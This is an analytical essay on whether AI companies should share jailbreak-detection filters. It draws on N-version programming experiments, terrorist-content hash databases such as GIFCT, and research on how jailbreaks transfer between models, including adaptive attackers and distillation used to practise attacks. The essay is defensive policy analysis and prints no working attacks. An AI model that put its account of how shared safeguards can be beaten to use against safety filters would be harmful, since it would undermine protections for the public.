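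Attackers also have more reason to work on breaking a filter that many companies share. FAR.AI estimates that finding a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 would cost at least $14,000. If five companies had different safeguards that were each this hard to beat, an attacker would have to spend at least $70,000 to get past all five. If they all relied on one filter and little else, $14,000 might be enough. Someone who sells jailbreaks could then offer the same one to customers of all five companies. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) cites earlier research on combined classifiers, which concluded that an attacker who targets a property the classifiers share can defeat them all with the effort needed to defeat one.

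Five companies that maintain one filter could also pool their spending on it, which might raise the cost of beating it well above $14,000. It is hard to predict whether the extra spending would outpace the extra attacks.

### Separately written programs that fail together

Pooling gives up less variety if the companies' filters already miss the same attacks. Filters from separate teams may not fail independently, which would mean that one filter's failure helps predict whether another will fail. The software engineers who proposed N-version programming assumed that failures would be independent. In this method, several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run at once, and the system uses the majority answer. Airbus used a two-program form of the idea to control the slats and flaps of its A310.

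Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities, in Virginia and California, each write a program for a simplified anti-missile system that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students all worked from one specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random cases and compared their outputs with those of a carefully checked reference program.

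The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. If failures had been independent, this would have happened on about 126 cases, a figure that follows from the test statistic Knight and Leveson reported. On two cases, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults the researchers found involved more than one program.

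Studying at the same university doesn't explain this, because the common faults Knight and Leveson had analysed all turned up at both universities. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but goes wrong at the limited precision the program used. Others recognised only one of the two angles at which three points lie in a straight line. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are simply harder, so different people get them wrong. They also raised the possibility that testing catches the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones.

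Advocates of N-version programming attacked the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misrepresenting it. The original claim was fairly modest. They had studied one small program and concluded that several versions may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that they are useless.

The idea that some cases are hard for everyone has a mathematical form, which Ghanem traces to the theorists Eckhardt and Lee. It also applies to filters. Suppose two filters catch all of the easy jailbreaks, which make up 80% of the total, and each independently misses half of the remaining 20%. Each filter then misses 10% of all jailbreaks. If their failures were independent overall, 1% of jailbreaks would get past both. Instead, a quarter of the hard ones do, which is 5% of the total. Even without any sharing, the two filters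 fail together five times as often as they would if their failures were independent overall.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the original experiment forty years later, with AI systems in place of the students. The researchers gave the old specification to 23 models, working through five coding tools, and asked each for programs in three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the entry test. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with only 115 expected if their failures were independent. Most of the failures occurred because the specification called for the smallest circle that contains three points, but many programs used the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger.

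Programs from different tools often got the same cases wrong. Of the 158 pairs in which the programs came from different tools and both had failed at least once, 87 failed on exactly the same cases.

Having several versions still helped. Ron and colleagues tested voting in every possible group of three programs, and the average number of failures per million cases fell from 387 to 131. Over half of the first average came from a single program with 10,469 failures, which any two better programs outvote, so the improvement is somewhat less impressive than it looks. Voting can't remove a mistake that two of the three programs share, and the worst groups still failed 419 times.

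*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira et al., 2026) found a similar pattern over a wider range of tasks, using 224 programming problems and twelve models. Groups of three programs achieved 43% of the gain in reliability they would have had if their failures were independent, and groups of five achieved 44%. When all the programs in a group came from the same model, the figure dropped below 30%.

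Findings about missile programs may not apply to filters, and only measurements of how often attacks transfer between companies can show how much their safeguards overlap. But these experiments suggest that there is probably some overlap already. They also suggest that pooling could reduce the variety that exists between companies, since mixed groups did better than groups built from one model. Ghanem warns that models from different companies may be less varied than they seem, because AI developers train on much of the same public text and test their models on the same benchmarks.

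### Two filters and one prompt

The damage from overlap depends on how an attacker meets the filters. Take two filters inside one company that check the same prompt, either of which can block it. The prompt gets through only if both fail. If the first filter misses a share *p*₁ of attacks and the second a share *p*₂, the share that gets past both is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here ρ (rho) is the correlation between the two filters' failures. It is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail on the same prompts. The first term is the result under independence, and the second is what the overlap adds. If each filter misses 10% of attacks, the first term is 1% and the square root is 9%, which gives these results:

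| Correlation (ρ) | Attacks that get past both filters | Share of the first filter's misses that the second one catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | None |

The example with easy and hard jailbreaks has a correlation of about 0.44. As Alotaibi and Ahmed point out, a second filter can still help when the correlation is positive. At 0.5, it stops nearly half of the attacks that the first one misses. But a company that assumed the filters were independent would expect 1% of attacks to get through both, and the true figure at that correlation would be more than five times as high.

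If a company backs up its own classifier with a pooled one, and both were trained on the same shared collection of jailbreaks, the pooled classifier may catch few of the attacks that the company's own misses. The company would do better with a backup that misses different attacks, even if that backup misses more overall.

The correlation can be misleading when one filter is much stronger than the other. Suppose the first misses 10% of attacks and the second misses only 2%, all of which the first also misses. The weaker filter adds nothing, yet ρ is only 0.43, the highest value these two miss rates allow. The formula also assumes that both filters receive the same text. Filters often run one after the other, and a safeguard that rewrites the prompt changes the text the next one receives.

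### Five companies and one attack

An attacker who can choose between companies needs to succeed at only one, whereas an attacker targeting a single company has to get past every layer of its safeguards. Both situations are familiar in computer security. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) lists "Attackers Only Need One Success" among the arguments that attack is easier than defence, and "Attackers must penetrate all defenses" among the arguments for the opposite view.

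Suppose five companies' safeguards each miss 10% of attacks, and an attacker tries one attack on all five. If the safeguards fail independently, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, and the chance that all five fail is 0.1⁵, or 0.001%. If the safeguards are identical, both chances are 10%. The middle column below uses the earlier example, in which each company misses half of the hardest 20% of attacks and none of the others.

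| | Independent safeguards | Partly alike | Identical safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one company fails | 41% | 19% | 10% |
| Chance that all five fail | 0.001% | 0.6% | 10% |
| Average number of companies that fail | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average harm, if harm grows with the square of the number of failures | 0.7 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

The average number of safeguard failures is the same in every column. Correlation only bunches them together, so more attacks fail everywhere and more succeed everywhere.

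This bunching is good for the public when an attacker needs only one model to comply. Someone seeking help with a chemical weapon has a 41% chance of getting it from five independent companies and a 10% chance from five identical ones. Bruce Schneier, who helped write the 2003 warning about Windows, later made much the same argument against it. Schneier on Security's *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010) argues that a network is mostly as secure as its weakest component, so a diverse network is less secure because an attacker can target any of its parts. Schneier also thought a little variety was nearly worthless. South American potatoes come in hundreds of varieties, but a company can choose between only a few operating systems, and he thought two were little better than one. The table suggests that he overstated this for a single attack, since even a handful of independent safeguards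 are very unlikely to all fail. His view is more accurate for attackers who have the resources to break each system separately.

Bunching is bad when harm grows faster than the number of failures. The last row of the table assumes that one failure does one unit of harm and five simultaneous failures do 25. The square is only an illustration, but there are reasons to expect simultaneous failures to do disproportionate harm. A company whose safeguards fail can suspend its model while honest users switch to a competitor. If every company's safeguards fail in the same week, suspending the models would leave those users with no model to switch to, and leaving them running would let attackers use all five. Criminals who use models to run cyberattacks at scale could draw on every company's computers at once, and responders would have to deal with all the attacks together.

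Every column of the table assumes that each company misses 10% of attacks, but a pooled filter might well miss fewer. If harm grows with the square of the number of safeguards that fail, five identical safeguards do as well as five independent ones once they miss only 2.8% of attacks. They need to miss only 6% to match the partly alike safeguards, which are probably closer to what companies have today. Someone who mainly fears all five failing at once would need a much better shared filter. It could miss no more than one attack in 100,000 if it is to match the table's 0.001% for independent safeguards.

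### Birman and Schneider's reply

In 2007 the US Air Force planned to put nearly identical software on all its new desktop computers, which worried security experts for the reasons Geer and colleagues had given. Ken Birman and Fred Schneider, computer scientists at Cornell University, held a workshop on the plan. The resulting report, *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Birman and Schneider, 2008), advised the Air Force to go ahead, provided it also addressed the new risks.

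They argued that uniformity helps against some attacks and makes others worse. Many attackers exploit mistakes in how a computer is set up. Experts can work out one configuration carefully and use it everywhere, but if every machine is different, somebody will almost certainly get one of them wrong. Uniformity makes things worse when the attacker exploits an error in the software itself, because every machine has the same error. Variety is also risky on a network where machines trust each other, because an attacker has many different weaknesses to choose from and can use one compromised machine to reach the rest.

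For errors in the software, Birman and Schneider recommended artificial diversity. Each time a program loads, the computer can randomly rearrange its layout in memory. Users notice no change, but an attack that depends on the original layout will usually crash the program instead of taking control of it. The Air Force's experts could then manage one configuration, while its machines would still differ in the ways that matter to an attacker.

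The experts' advice depended on configuration mistakes being the main problem. They believed this but could not confirm it, because the workshop had no data on how common each kind of attack was. For AI safeguards there is some evidence on this question, since the weaknesses FAR.AI found were all of known kinds that rival companies already defended against. A company that lacks a known defence is rather like a badly configured computer, and a good common filter could fix that quickly. But a prompt that exploits a blind spot in the classifier itself is more like an attack on a software error, and a common filter would spread that weakness to every member.

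By this reasoning, a shared filter would help most at companies whose safeguards are now weak. Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models did best in FAR.AI's tests, would gain the least and risk the most if they replaced their own filters with it. They could avoid most of the risk by keeping their own filters and adding the shared one.

Companies might also create artificial diversity by each training a different classifier on the same pooled material, if the resulting filters really differ. Birman and Schneider noted that rearranging a program doesn't help if the flaw lies in what the program is supposed to do, and the same limit would apply here. If the members' common written policy fails to mention some dangerous kind of request, classifiers trained on that policy will probably all let it through, however differently the companies train them. Ron and colleagues similarly traced many of the shared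 failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

### Attackers who adapt

The calculations above treat attacks as random. Knight and Leveson's million test cases were random, and two or more programs failed together on only 1,255 of them, or about 0.1%. An attacker who knew which cases these were would use only those. Similarly, the correlation that testers measure with ordinary jailbreaks may poorly predict how often filters fail together against an attacker who is looking for prompts that several of them miss.

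Attackers also get more than one try. Suppose each new attack has a 10% chance of beating any given company, and the attacker tries every attack on all five companies. The average number of attacks they have to invent is then:

| The attacker wants to beat | Independent safeguards | Identical safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Any one company | 2.4 | 10 |
| All five companies | 22 | 10 |

A persistent attacker eventually succeeds in every case, so correlation between safeguards affects the effort required more than the chance of success. When safeguards are identical, beating one company takes about four times as much effort, but beating all of them takes less than half as much.

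Even these figures assume that attacks don't build on earlier ones and that the 10% never changes. The second assumption is probably the weakest part of the case for a common filter. Attackers learn from their failures, and what they learn about a shared filter at one company is useful at the others. Birman and Schneider observed that when a standard becomes widespread, attackers have more reason to invest in breaking it. A filter that misses 10% of attacks when one company uses it may miss more when five companies use it and the attackers of all five are trying to beat it. The advantage in the first row of the table would then shrink, and it would disappear if each new attack had a 41% chance of beating the shared filter.

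Artificial diversity also works less well for filters than for memory layouts. A wrong guess about a program's memory layout usually crashes the program, which somebody may notice, whereas a failed jailbreak only produces a refusal, and the attacker can try again at once. Variety between filters therefore protects companies better if they monitor accounts well enough to cut off people who keep trying.

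Some of the uncertainty favours the defenders. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that even if attackers can get every harmful request past each of two filters, there may be no single prompt that gets past both. A prompt that reads smoothly may get past a filter that checks for strange text, but the smoothness won't help it past a filter that checks meaning. An attacker who faces both filters has to get the same prompt past each, which may be much harder than beating them separately. They conclude that tests of separate filters can't predict how a whole stack will perform, and that testers have to attack the assembled system.

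Defenders can adapt too. If all five companies used one classifier on a central service, a single repair would fix the flaw for all of them on the same day, even those that would have been slow to fix it themselves. But a faulty update would reach them all just as quickly, as antivirus companies have found.

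## The case that a shared list spreads one body's mistakes

A wrong entry on a shared list can reach every member as quickly as a faulty update, and it mostly harms honest users. Some critics of pooling therefore worry more about one organisation's mistake blocking somebody everywhere at once than about attackers getting past a common filter. Their evidence comes mainly from social media, where companies have used common lists of banned pictures and videos for over fifteen years.

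The legal scholar Evelyn Douek gave the argument its name in *The Rise of Content Cartels* (2020), which applies the word "cartel" to platforms that jointly remove content or people without adequate oversight. Much of the essay explains why platforms need to cooperate. A terrorist group that loses its accounts on one service moves to the next, and small companies can't build the tools that large ones have. But Douek objects that nobody outside the cooperating companies checks the result.

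### From child abuse images to terrorist videos

Shared lists began with child sexual abuse images, the easiest case. In 2009 Microsoft and the researcher Hany Farid developed PhotoDNA, which turns a picture into a perceptual hash. Non-profits such as the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) in Britain keep databases of hashes of these images, and companies check uploads against them. Facebook adopted PhotoDNA in 2010, Twitter in 2011 and Google in 2016. Douek accepts a common list here, given proper oversight, because the material is harmful in every context and almost everyone agrees on what it is.

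Mistakes still happened. In 2008 the IWF listed the cover of *Virgin Killer*, an album by the rock band Scorpions. British internet providers then blocked the band's Wikipedia page, and most people in the country could no longer edit any page on Wikipedia.

Child-safety groups now exchange more than hashes. In 2023 the Tech Coalition, an industry body, launched Lantern, a programme through which companies share accounts, email addresses, web links and keywords that they connect with child exploitation. The coalition describes these signals as clues for an investigation, not as proof. The coalition has 60 members, including the chipmaker NVIDIA and the image-generation company Stability AI, which both joined in 2025, according to its *Annual transparency report 2025*. Signals about accounts are harder to check than hashes of pictures. A reviewer with a copy of the picture can see what is wrong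 with it, but the case against an account may rest on records that only the company that shared the signal holds.

Platforms hesitated before extending the model to terrorism. In 2016 executives objected that people disagree about what counts as terrorist speech, and one predicted that governments would "all come knocking" once they heard of a central database. But European legislators had threatened to act after the attacks in Paris and Brussels, and the companies announced a database by the end of the year. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) followed in 2017. It grew again after a gunman broadcast his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019.

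Douek sees this as part of a pattern in which a serious threat appears, people raise objections, the companies agree to a narrow exception, and the exception widens. By 2020 politicians and researchers were proposing similar cooperation against foreign influence campaigns, faked videos and hate speech. Each is harder to define than child abuse imagery, so mistakes become more likely just as more companies start to act on them.

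### What sharing does to a mistake

Suppose a platform takes down a journalist's video because another company wrongly listed it as propaganda. The journalist can complain to the platform, but it didn't make the original judgement and may not know who did. The journalist would also have to appeal separately to each platform that removed the video. When Douek wrote, nobody outside GIFCT's membership could see what the database contained or who had added each entry, and no independent body could audit or overturn an entry.

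Cooperation can also make a decision look better justified than it is. After Christchurch, GIFCT's members announced they had added over 800 hashes to the database. Outsiders couldn't tell whether these included news reports with short clips of the footage, or how many of the altered copies in circulation the hashes covered. Douek adds that a technical word like "hashing" can hide that a person had to decide what to ban. When a video disappears from every platform, the public may assume that several companies reviewed it and agreed, when perhaps only one reviewed it.

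A shared list also gives large companies power over small ones. GIFCT's members don't have to remove content that matches the list, but a company with few staff may not have time to check each match, in which case it ends up applying Facebook's or YouTube's judgment of what counts as terrorism.

But a shared list can also reduce wrongful blocking when the alternative is cruder. JustPaste.it, a site for sharing text and pictures, had a single employee, its Polish founder, when supporters of the Islamic State began using it for propaganda. He could not moderate Arabic, and one option was to remove everything in that language, which would have silenced far more innocent people than a few bad hashes. The database let him remove material more selectively. AI companies with small safety teams may be in a similar position.

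### How GIFCT's database works

When a member finds a suspect video on its service, it decides whether the video meets GIFCT's criteria. If so, the member computes a hash of the video and adds the hash to the database, with labels describing the content and, where relevant, the group behind it. GIFCT never receives the video. Other members regularly query the database and compare its hashes with material on their own services.

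According to GIFCT's website, the database accepts two types of hash. A cryptographic hash identifies only exact copies, because changing one pixel produces a completely different hash. A perceptual hash also finds near copies. PDQ, Meta's perceptual hash for still pictures, reduces each picture to 256 ones and zeros. Software compares two pictures by counting the positions where their hashes differ. Unrelated pictures typically differ in about 128 positions, and Meta suggests treating a difference of 31 or fewer as a match. A higher limit catches more altered copies but also more unrelated pictures.

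After a match, each member decides what to do under its own rules, so one may delete a video that another leaves up with a warning or sends to a reviewer.

The criteria have widened. At first members could add only pictures and videos from groups on a United Nations sanctions list, which covers al-Qaida and the Islamic State. In 2019 GIFCT extended them to footage that attackers had recorded or broadcast themselves. After a review in 2021 it added attackers' manifestos, branded propaganda in PDF form and links to pages that host such material. GIFCT reasonably justifies part of this expansion by saying that the old criteria reflected a bias in counterterrorism towards Islamist groups.

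At the end of 2024 the database held about 2.3 million hashes of 408,000 distinct items, GIFCT (2025) reported. About 330,000 of the items were pictures, 78,000 were videos and only 200 were texts from PDFs. There are more than five hashes for each item, presumably because members hash altered copies separately and use several methods. About 91% of the hashes had a label for the type of behaviour:

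| Behaviour label | Share of labelled hashes |
|---|---|
| Glorification of terrorist acts | 75.9% |
| Graphic violence connected with an attack | 16.7% |
| Recruitment and instruction | 5.3% |
| Imminent, credible threats | 2.1% |

The largest category is the one Douek singled out as notoriously vague. Footage of a known attack is fairly easy to recognise, but whether a video glorifies the attack or reports on it is often a matter of opinion. GIFCT says its criteria cover severe content that members strongly agree on. That would limit the problem if members apply the criteria consistently.

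GIFCT had four members at its start, 33 at the end of 2024 and 44 by November 2026 (GIFCT, 2026). Not all of them use the database. *Our Impact in 2025* (GIFCT, 2026) lists Anthropic among the seven platforms that joined in 2025. GIFCT also has a procedure for alerting members during an attack with an online element, when they have the least time to check what others send them. It used the procedure 14 times in 2025, up from seven in 2024.

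### Altered copies and false matches

People who want to spread a banned picture can try to change it until its hash no longer matches. Jain, Crețu and de Montjoye (2022) tested this attack on perceptual hashing in *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*. Their software made small changes to a large collection of pictures without access to the inner workings of the hashing methods. Over 99.9% of the pictures escaped detection while still showing the same content.

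Raising the limit for a match would make this harder, but the same researchers estimated that in a system that scans private messages, limits high enough to hinder the attack would probably flag more than a billion pictures a day. Most people who repost a video don't run such attack software, so the attack shows what a determined opponent could do rather than how a hash list ordinarily performs.

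Harmless pictures can also occasionally match banned ones by accident. Dwyer (2021), in *ImageNet contains naturally occurring NeuralHash collisions*, ran a hashing method from Apple on about 1.4 million pictures from a standard research collection. Out of about a trillion possible pairs, he found two pairs of unrelated pictures with identical hashes. But Dwyer counted only identical hashes, and a system that accepts near matches will make more errors.

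Even a very low error rate matters on a large platform. Suppose a company checks a billion uploads a day, of which 1,000 are listed terrorist items, and it catches 950 of these. If one harmless upload in a million also matches, the company will flag about 1,000 harmless uploads as well. A human reviewer could sort out the matches in a day or two, but if the company removes every match automatically, slightly more than half of its removals will be mistakes.

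People can also produce false matches on purpose. *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2022) showed that slight changes to a picture could either prevent a match with Apple's method or force one. Someone could therefore make a harmless-looking picture that a platform would mistake for a banned one, and send it to a person they wanted to get into trouble. If a human reviewed the match, they would see the mistake at once.

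If a militant group and a human rights archive post the same video, the hashes match. Better hashing can't distinguish the two posts, because a hash doesn't record who posted the video or why.

### Deleted evidence

The Syrian Archive, which preserves evidence of human rights abuses in Syria, has had a long dispute with YouTube over the deletion of more than 100,000 of its videos. Douek cites this as an example of how often platforms make mistakes. YouTube could have deleted the videos using only its own systems, so the example doesn't show that the shared database was responsible. But if a company adds hashes of such videos to the database, copies that investigators have stored on other platforms will match too.

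Governments make similar mistakes. In April 2019 a French police unit told the Internet Archive, a digital library, that over 500 of its web addresses contained terrorist propaganda. The addresses included a page of out-of-copyright books from Project Gutenberg, a large collection of Grateful Dead recordings and broadcasts from C-SPAN, the American channel that televises Congress. The notice went only to the Archive, which could see the errors. Governments can't add entries to GIFCT's database, but they can press a member to remove something, and the member may then add it to the database.

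Over time, a wrong hash can become impossible to check. Each company keeps deleted content for a limited period, then destroys it to comply with privacy law. Nobody can reconstruct a video from its hash, and GIFCT has no copy. GIFCT notes that a member can choose to withdraw a hash once it no longer holds the original. If it doesn't, other companies can judge the hash only when a copy of the video turns up on their own services.

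The human rights assessment that GIFCT commissioned in December 2020 and published in July 2021 recommended work on legal exceptions for content with value as evidence. GIFCT (2022) listed this work as ongoing, with a report on privacy and data access as its main output so far. Such exceptions would let platforms preserve a removed video for investigators and courts, but wouldn't restore it to public view.

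### Dangaard v. Instagram

A California lawsuit raised the possibility of someone listing a competitor's business on purpose. Three adult performers who worked with rivals of the subscription site OnlyFans sued Meta and companies behind OnlyFans in 2022. They alleged that OnlyFans had bribed Meta employees to put performers who used rival sites on Meta's internal list of dangerous individuals and organisations, which is meant for terrorists and similar groups. They also alleged that Meta had passed hashes of their content to other platforms through GIFCT's database, making their posts harder to find there too, according to Law Street Media's *Adult Entertainers Prevail in Biz Conspiracy Case Against Meta Platforms*.

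The headline refers to an early ruling in which Judge William Alsup let the case continue without deciding whether the claims were true. He pointed to allegations about wire transfers, among other things. Courthouse News quoted him as writing that employing people in content moderation "predictably and plausibly creates the risk" that some will deliberately remove content they shouldn't.

In August 2023 Alsup dismissed OnlyFans' British parent company from the case because his court had no jurisdiction over it, as Bloomberg Law's *OnlyFans Wins Dismissal in Instagram Traffic Conspiracy Case* (2023) reported. Meta (2024) then asked for judgment without a trial. It argued that the promised whistleblowers, bank records and internal documents had never appeared, that nobody had taken bribes, and that it had only enforced its rules on links to pornographic sites. On 23 September 2024 Alsup ruled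 for Meta because the performers had failed to show that it interfered with their contracts or competed unfairly by adding them to the list, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Beats Lawsuit Claiming it Blacklisted OnlyFans Competitors* (2024).

The case is therefore evidence of how hard it would be to prove or disprove that a company misused a shared list, rather than an example of such misuse. Eslinger (2024), in *Adult Actresses' Blacklist Suit Against Meta Nixed Before Trial*, reported that Alsup wrote that he had "no choice" but to rule as he did, and criticised Meta's "questionable recordkeeping". If a list doesn't record who added each entry and why, a person wrongly added may be unable to prove it, and a falsely accused company has trouble clearing its name. The alleged scheme would have been a form of poisoning, which antivirus companies have also accused each other of.

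### How much checking helps

GIFCT has responded to several of the criticisms. After the 2021 assessment by the non-profit Business for Social Responsibility, it tracked its progress on 47 recommendations, adopted a human rights policy and took over management of the database from Meta. It also carried out its first quality check on a sample of hashes, though this was not the independent audit Douek wanted. A recommendation to develop measures of how members use the database was still awaiting a decision in late 2022. As the assessment observed, GIFCT is often one step removed from any harm because its members decide what to take down. For the same reason, a wronged user has trouble finding anyone responsible.

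Labels help a recipient decide how much to trust an entry. A platform might act automatically on footage from Christchurch but review anything that another member has labelled as glorification. GIFCT's *Insight* explains that members can also record whether they agree with an entry, and that everyone who takes part can see their answers. At the end of 2024, only about 2% of the hashes had any feedback, nearly all of it in agreement. That could mean the entries are mostly sound, or that members comment on the obvious ones. For the other 98%, the database contains only the opinion of the company that added the hash.

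The IWF's staff, by contrast, look at every picture or video before they add it, and a separate team checks their assessments, according to the IWF's *All-time hash data*. Staff assessed 514,831 items in 2025. The IWF can check every item because it runs the list itself and the law gives it a fairly clear standard.

GIFCT relies more on letting each member decide what a match means. This is a good answer to the criticism that it forces one company's rules on another, but it assumes that members have time to review matches. The Global Network Initiative's *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* warns that smaller platforms have less capacity to review shared material, which could make the risks worse.

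As a rough calculation, suppose five companies each add 1,000 entries a year to their lists. One in a hundred entries is wrong, no two companies list the same thing, and reviewers reject 80% of the wrong entries they check from other companies.

| Arrangement | Wrong entries active at each company | Wrong entries active at all five |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody shares | 10 | 0 |
| Every entry takes effect everywhere at once | 50 | 50 |
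| Each company reviews every entry from the others | 18 | About 0.1 |
| An entry takes effect everywhere once one other company confirms it | 10 | 10 |

Under automatic sharing, 1% of the entries are still wrong, and each company gains the others' correct entries. But the person behind a wrong entry, who could otherwise go to one of the other four companies, is now shut out of all five.

Separate reviews almost eliminate that outcome but require each company to examine 4,000 entries a year. Confirmation by one other company takes a quarter of the work but leaves ten people shut out everywhere. The figure of 0.1 holds only if reviewers make mistakes independently. If they all misjudge some of the same entries, as many of Knight and Leveson's programmers made mistakes on the same test cases, it could rise as high as 10. In principle GIFCT resembles the third row, but a small member that removes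 whatever matches is effectively in the second.

Douek proposed that a successful appeal on one platform should correct the error in the shared database for everyone, so users wouldn't have to appeal to each platform separately. Platforms would need to record which database entry caused each removal.

### Why prompts are harder to list

AI companies could use existing hash lists much as social networks do, to check the pictures and files that users upload. Hash lists are less suitable for text. The 200 texts in GIFCT's database make up about 0.05% of its items, partly because few texts meet its criteria and partly because a written request can be worded in endless ways. A banned video is still recognisable after someone crops it, but a user can rewrite a harmful request using hardly any of the original words, or make it harmless by changing one word.

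A system could compare meanings by turning each text into a series of numbers and measuring the distance between the two series. Someone would again have to decide how close two texts must be to count as a match. A question about how a virus spreads through a hospital may be very close in meaning to one about how to spread it there, and a nurse and an attacker might ask the first question in identical words.

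Some jailbreaks, such as a long, peculiar template with few innocent uses, would still be fairly safe to list, but the everyday programming requests that got past Claude Fable 5's safeguards would not be. By Douek's reasoning, companies should share lists where the category is narrow and widely agreed on, and make and defend their own decisions where it is contested. Instructions for making a nerve agent are probably a narrow, agreed category, while much of cybersecurity is probably contested.

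A chatbot's wrongful refusal is easier to recover from than a wrongful deletion, because a researcher whose prompt matches a bad entry can reword the prompt, and no evidence disappears. But the mistake is easier to miss. The owner and viewers of a deleted video notice that it is gone, whereas people expect chatbots to refuse some requests. Users also can't tell whether a refusal came from the model, the company's own filter or an entry that a competitor added, so they are unlikely to complain to the right company, and the entry may stay on the list for years.

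Mistaken entries about accounts would do more damage. If one company mistook a small laboratory for a weapons project, the laboratory couldn't get around the entry by rewording its prompts. A list of customers suspected of distillation might also include the companies' own competitors, and an agreement to refuse service to a competitor can raise legal questions about group boycotts.

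## Whether different companies' safeguards already share weaknesses

The more often jailbreaks that beat one company's safeguards already beat the others', the less variety companies would lose by adopting a common filter. Researchers have mostly studied this by measuring transfer, or how often an attack built against one model also works on another. Their evidence is best for open-weight models, which often have no safeguard except their own refusal training. They have less evidence on the filters that companies run around commercial models, because an outsider usually sees only whether a request got through.

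### How researchers discovered transfer

*Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026), by Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, traces the transfer of attacks between models back to image classifiers. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues found that very slight changes to a picture, designed to fool one classifier, often fooled others too. In 2016 Papernot and colleagues turned this into a method for attackers who can't see inside a target model, who build the attack on a substitute and then try it on the target. In 2023 Zou and colleagues extended the method to chatbots in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They automatically developed jailbreaks on open models and found that these also worked on commercial ones.

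Later attempts gave mixed results, especially against models with heavy safety training. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (later retitled *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*), Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tried to predict when a jailbreak would transfer. They applied 33 known jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests, then collected ten responses to each of the 10,329 resulting prompts from each of 20 open models in Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma families. Another model scored every response from 0 to 1 for how much harmful help it gave. A jailbreak's strength was the average of its ten scores, and it counted as successful if its highest score was at least 0.5.

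They also measured how similar the models were. They gave every model the same 10,000 ordinary instructions and, for each one, listed the 100 others whose internal representations in that model were closest to it. Two models count as similar if their lists overlap a lot. Because the instructions were harmless, this measures how the models represent ordinary text, not how they refuse requests.

The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. Every pair of very similar models fit this pattern, though some dissimilar pairs also shared many weaknesses. The relationship was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters, so it may also hold for the much larger models that companies sell.

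Angell and colleagues then made models more alike by training a student model on a teacher model's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. They did this for three pairs from different families, and in one pair similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. Jailbreaks that were strong on the student then worked more often on the teacher, although the student had never seen the teacher answer a harmful request. This gives AI companies another reason to share signs of adversarial distillation, since a firm that copies a model can also use the copy to practise attacks on the original. Jailbreaks can also carry over between models with common ancestry. *One Leak Away* (2025) found that a base model's internal workings predict, with about 75% accuracy, which jailbreaks will also work on a model fine-tuned from it.

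Angell and colleagues conclude that further safety training can't fix this, and recommend separate classifiers outside the model. A company that builds its own classifier could share fewer weaknesses with its rivals. If the companies all used the same classifier, they would share all of its weaknesses, whereas their models share only some.

### How many attacks it takes to break a whole group

Transfer rates compare two models at a time, so they don't tell an attacker how many jailbreaks it would take to break most of the models on the market. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues proposed a measure of this called systemic adversarial robustness (SAR). It is the smallest number of distinct attacks that together break a chosen share of a pool of models, divided by the number of models in the pool:

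SAR = *k* / *M*

Here *M* is the number of models and *k* is the smallest number of attacks that reaches the chosen share. A low value means a few attacks are enough. If no set of attacks reaches the share, the value is 1.

Suppose a pool has four models, A, B, C and D, and an attacker has four attacks. Each model falls to exactly one attack, so every model has an attack success rate of 25%. The pool can still be in very different states:

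| What the attacks break | Attacks needed for all four models | SAR for all four | Attacks needed for three models | SAR for three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One breaks A, B, C and D, and the others break nothing | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| One breaks A, B and C, another breaks D, and the others break nothing | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Each breaks a different model | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0.75 |

Someone who tested the models separately would see no difference between the three rows.

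Finding the fewest attacks that together break every model is a set-cover problem, the task of covering a group with as few of the available sets as possible. No known method solves every large case quickly, and nobody has a complete list of attacks to choose from. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore look for one attack that breaks as many models as possible, set those models aside, and repeat with the rest.

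This search can overestimate the number of attacks needed. Suppose one attack breaks models 1 to 3 and another breaks models 4 to 6, so two attacks cover all six. If a third attack breaks models 2 to 5, the search picks it first because it breaks four models, then needs two more attacks for models 1 and 6, for a total of three. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues proved that the count for eight models is at most about 3.1 times the true minimum, provided each step finds the best attack available. Real searches miss attacks, so the published figures are upper limits with no guarantee of how close they are to the true minimum.

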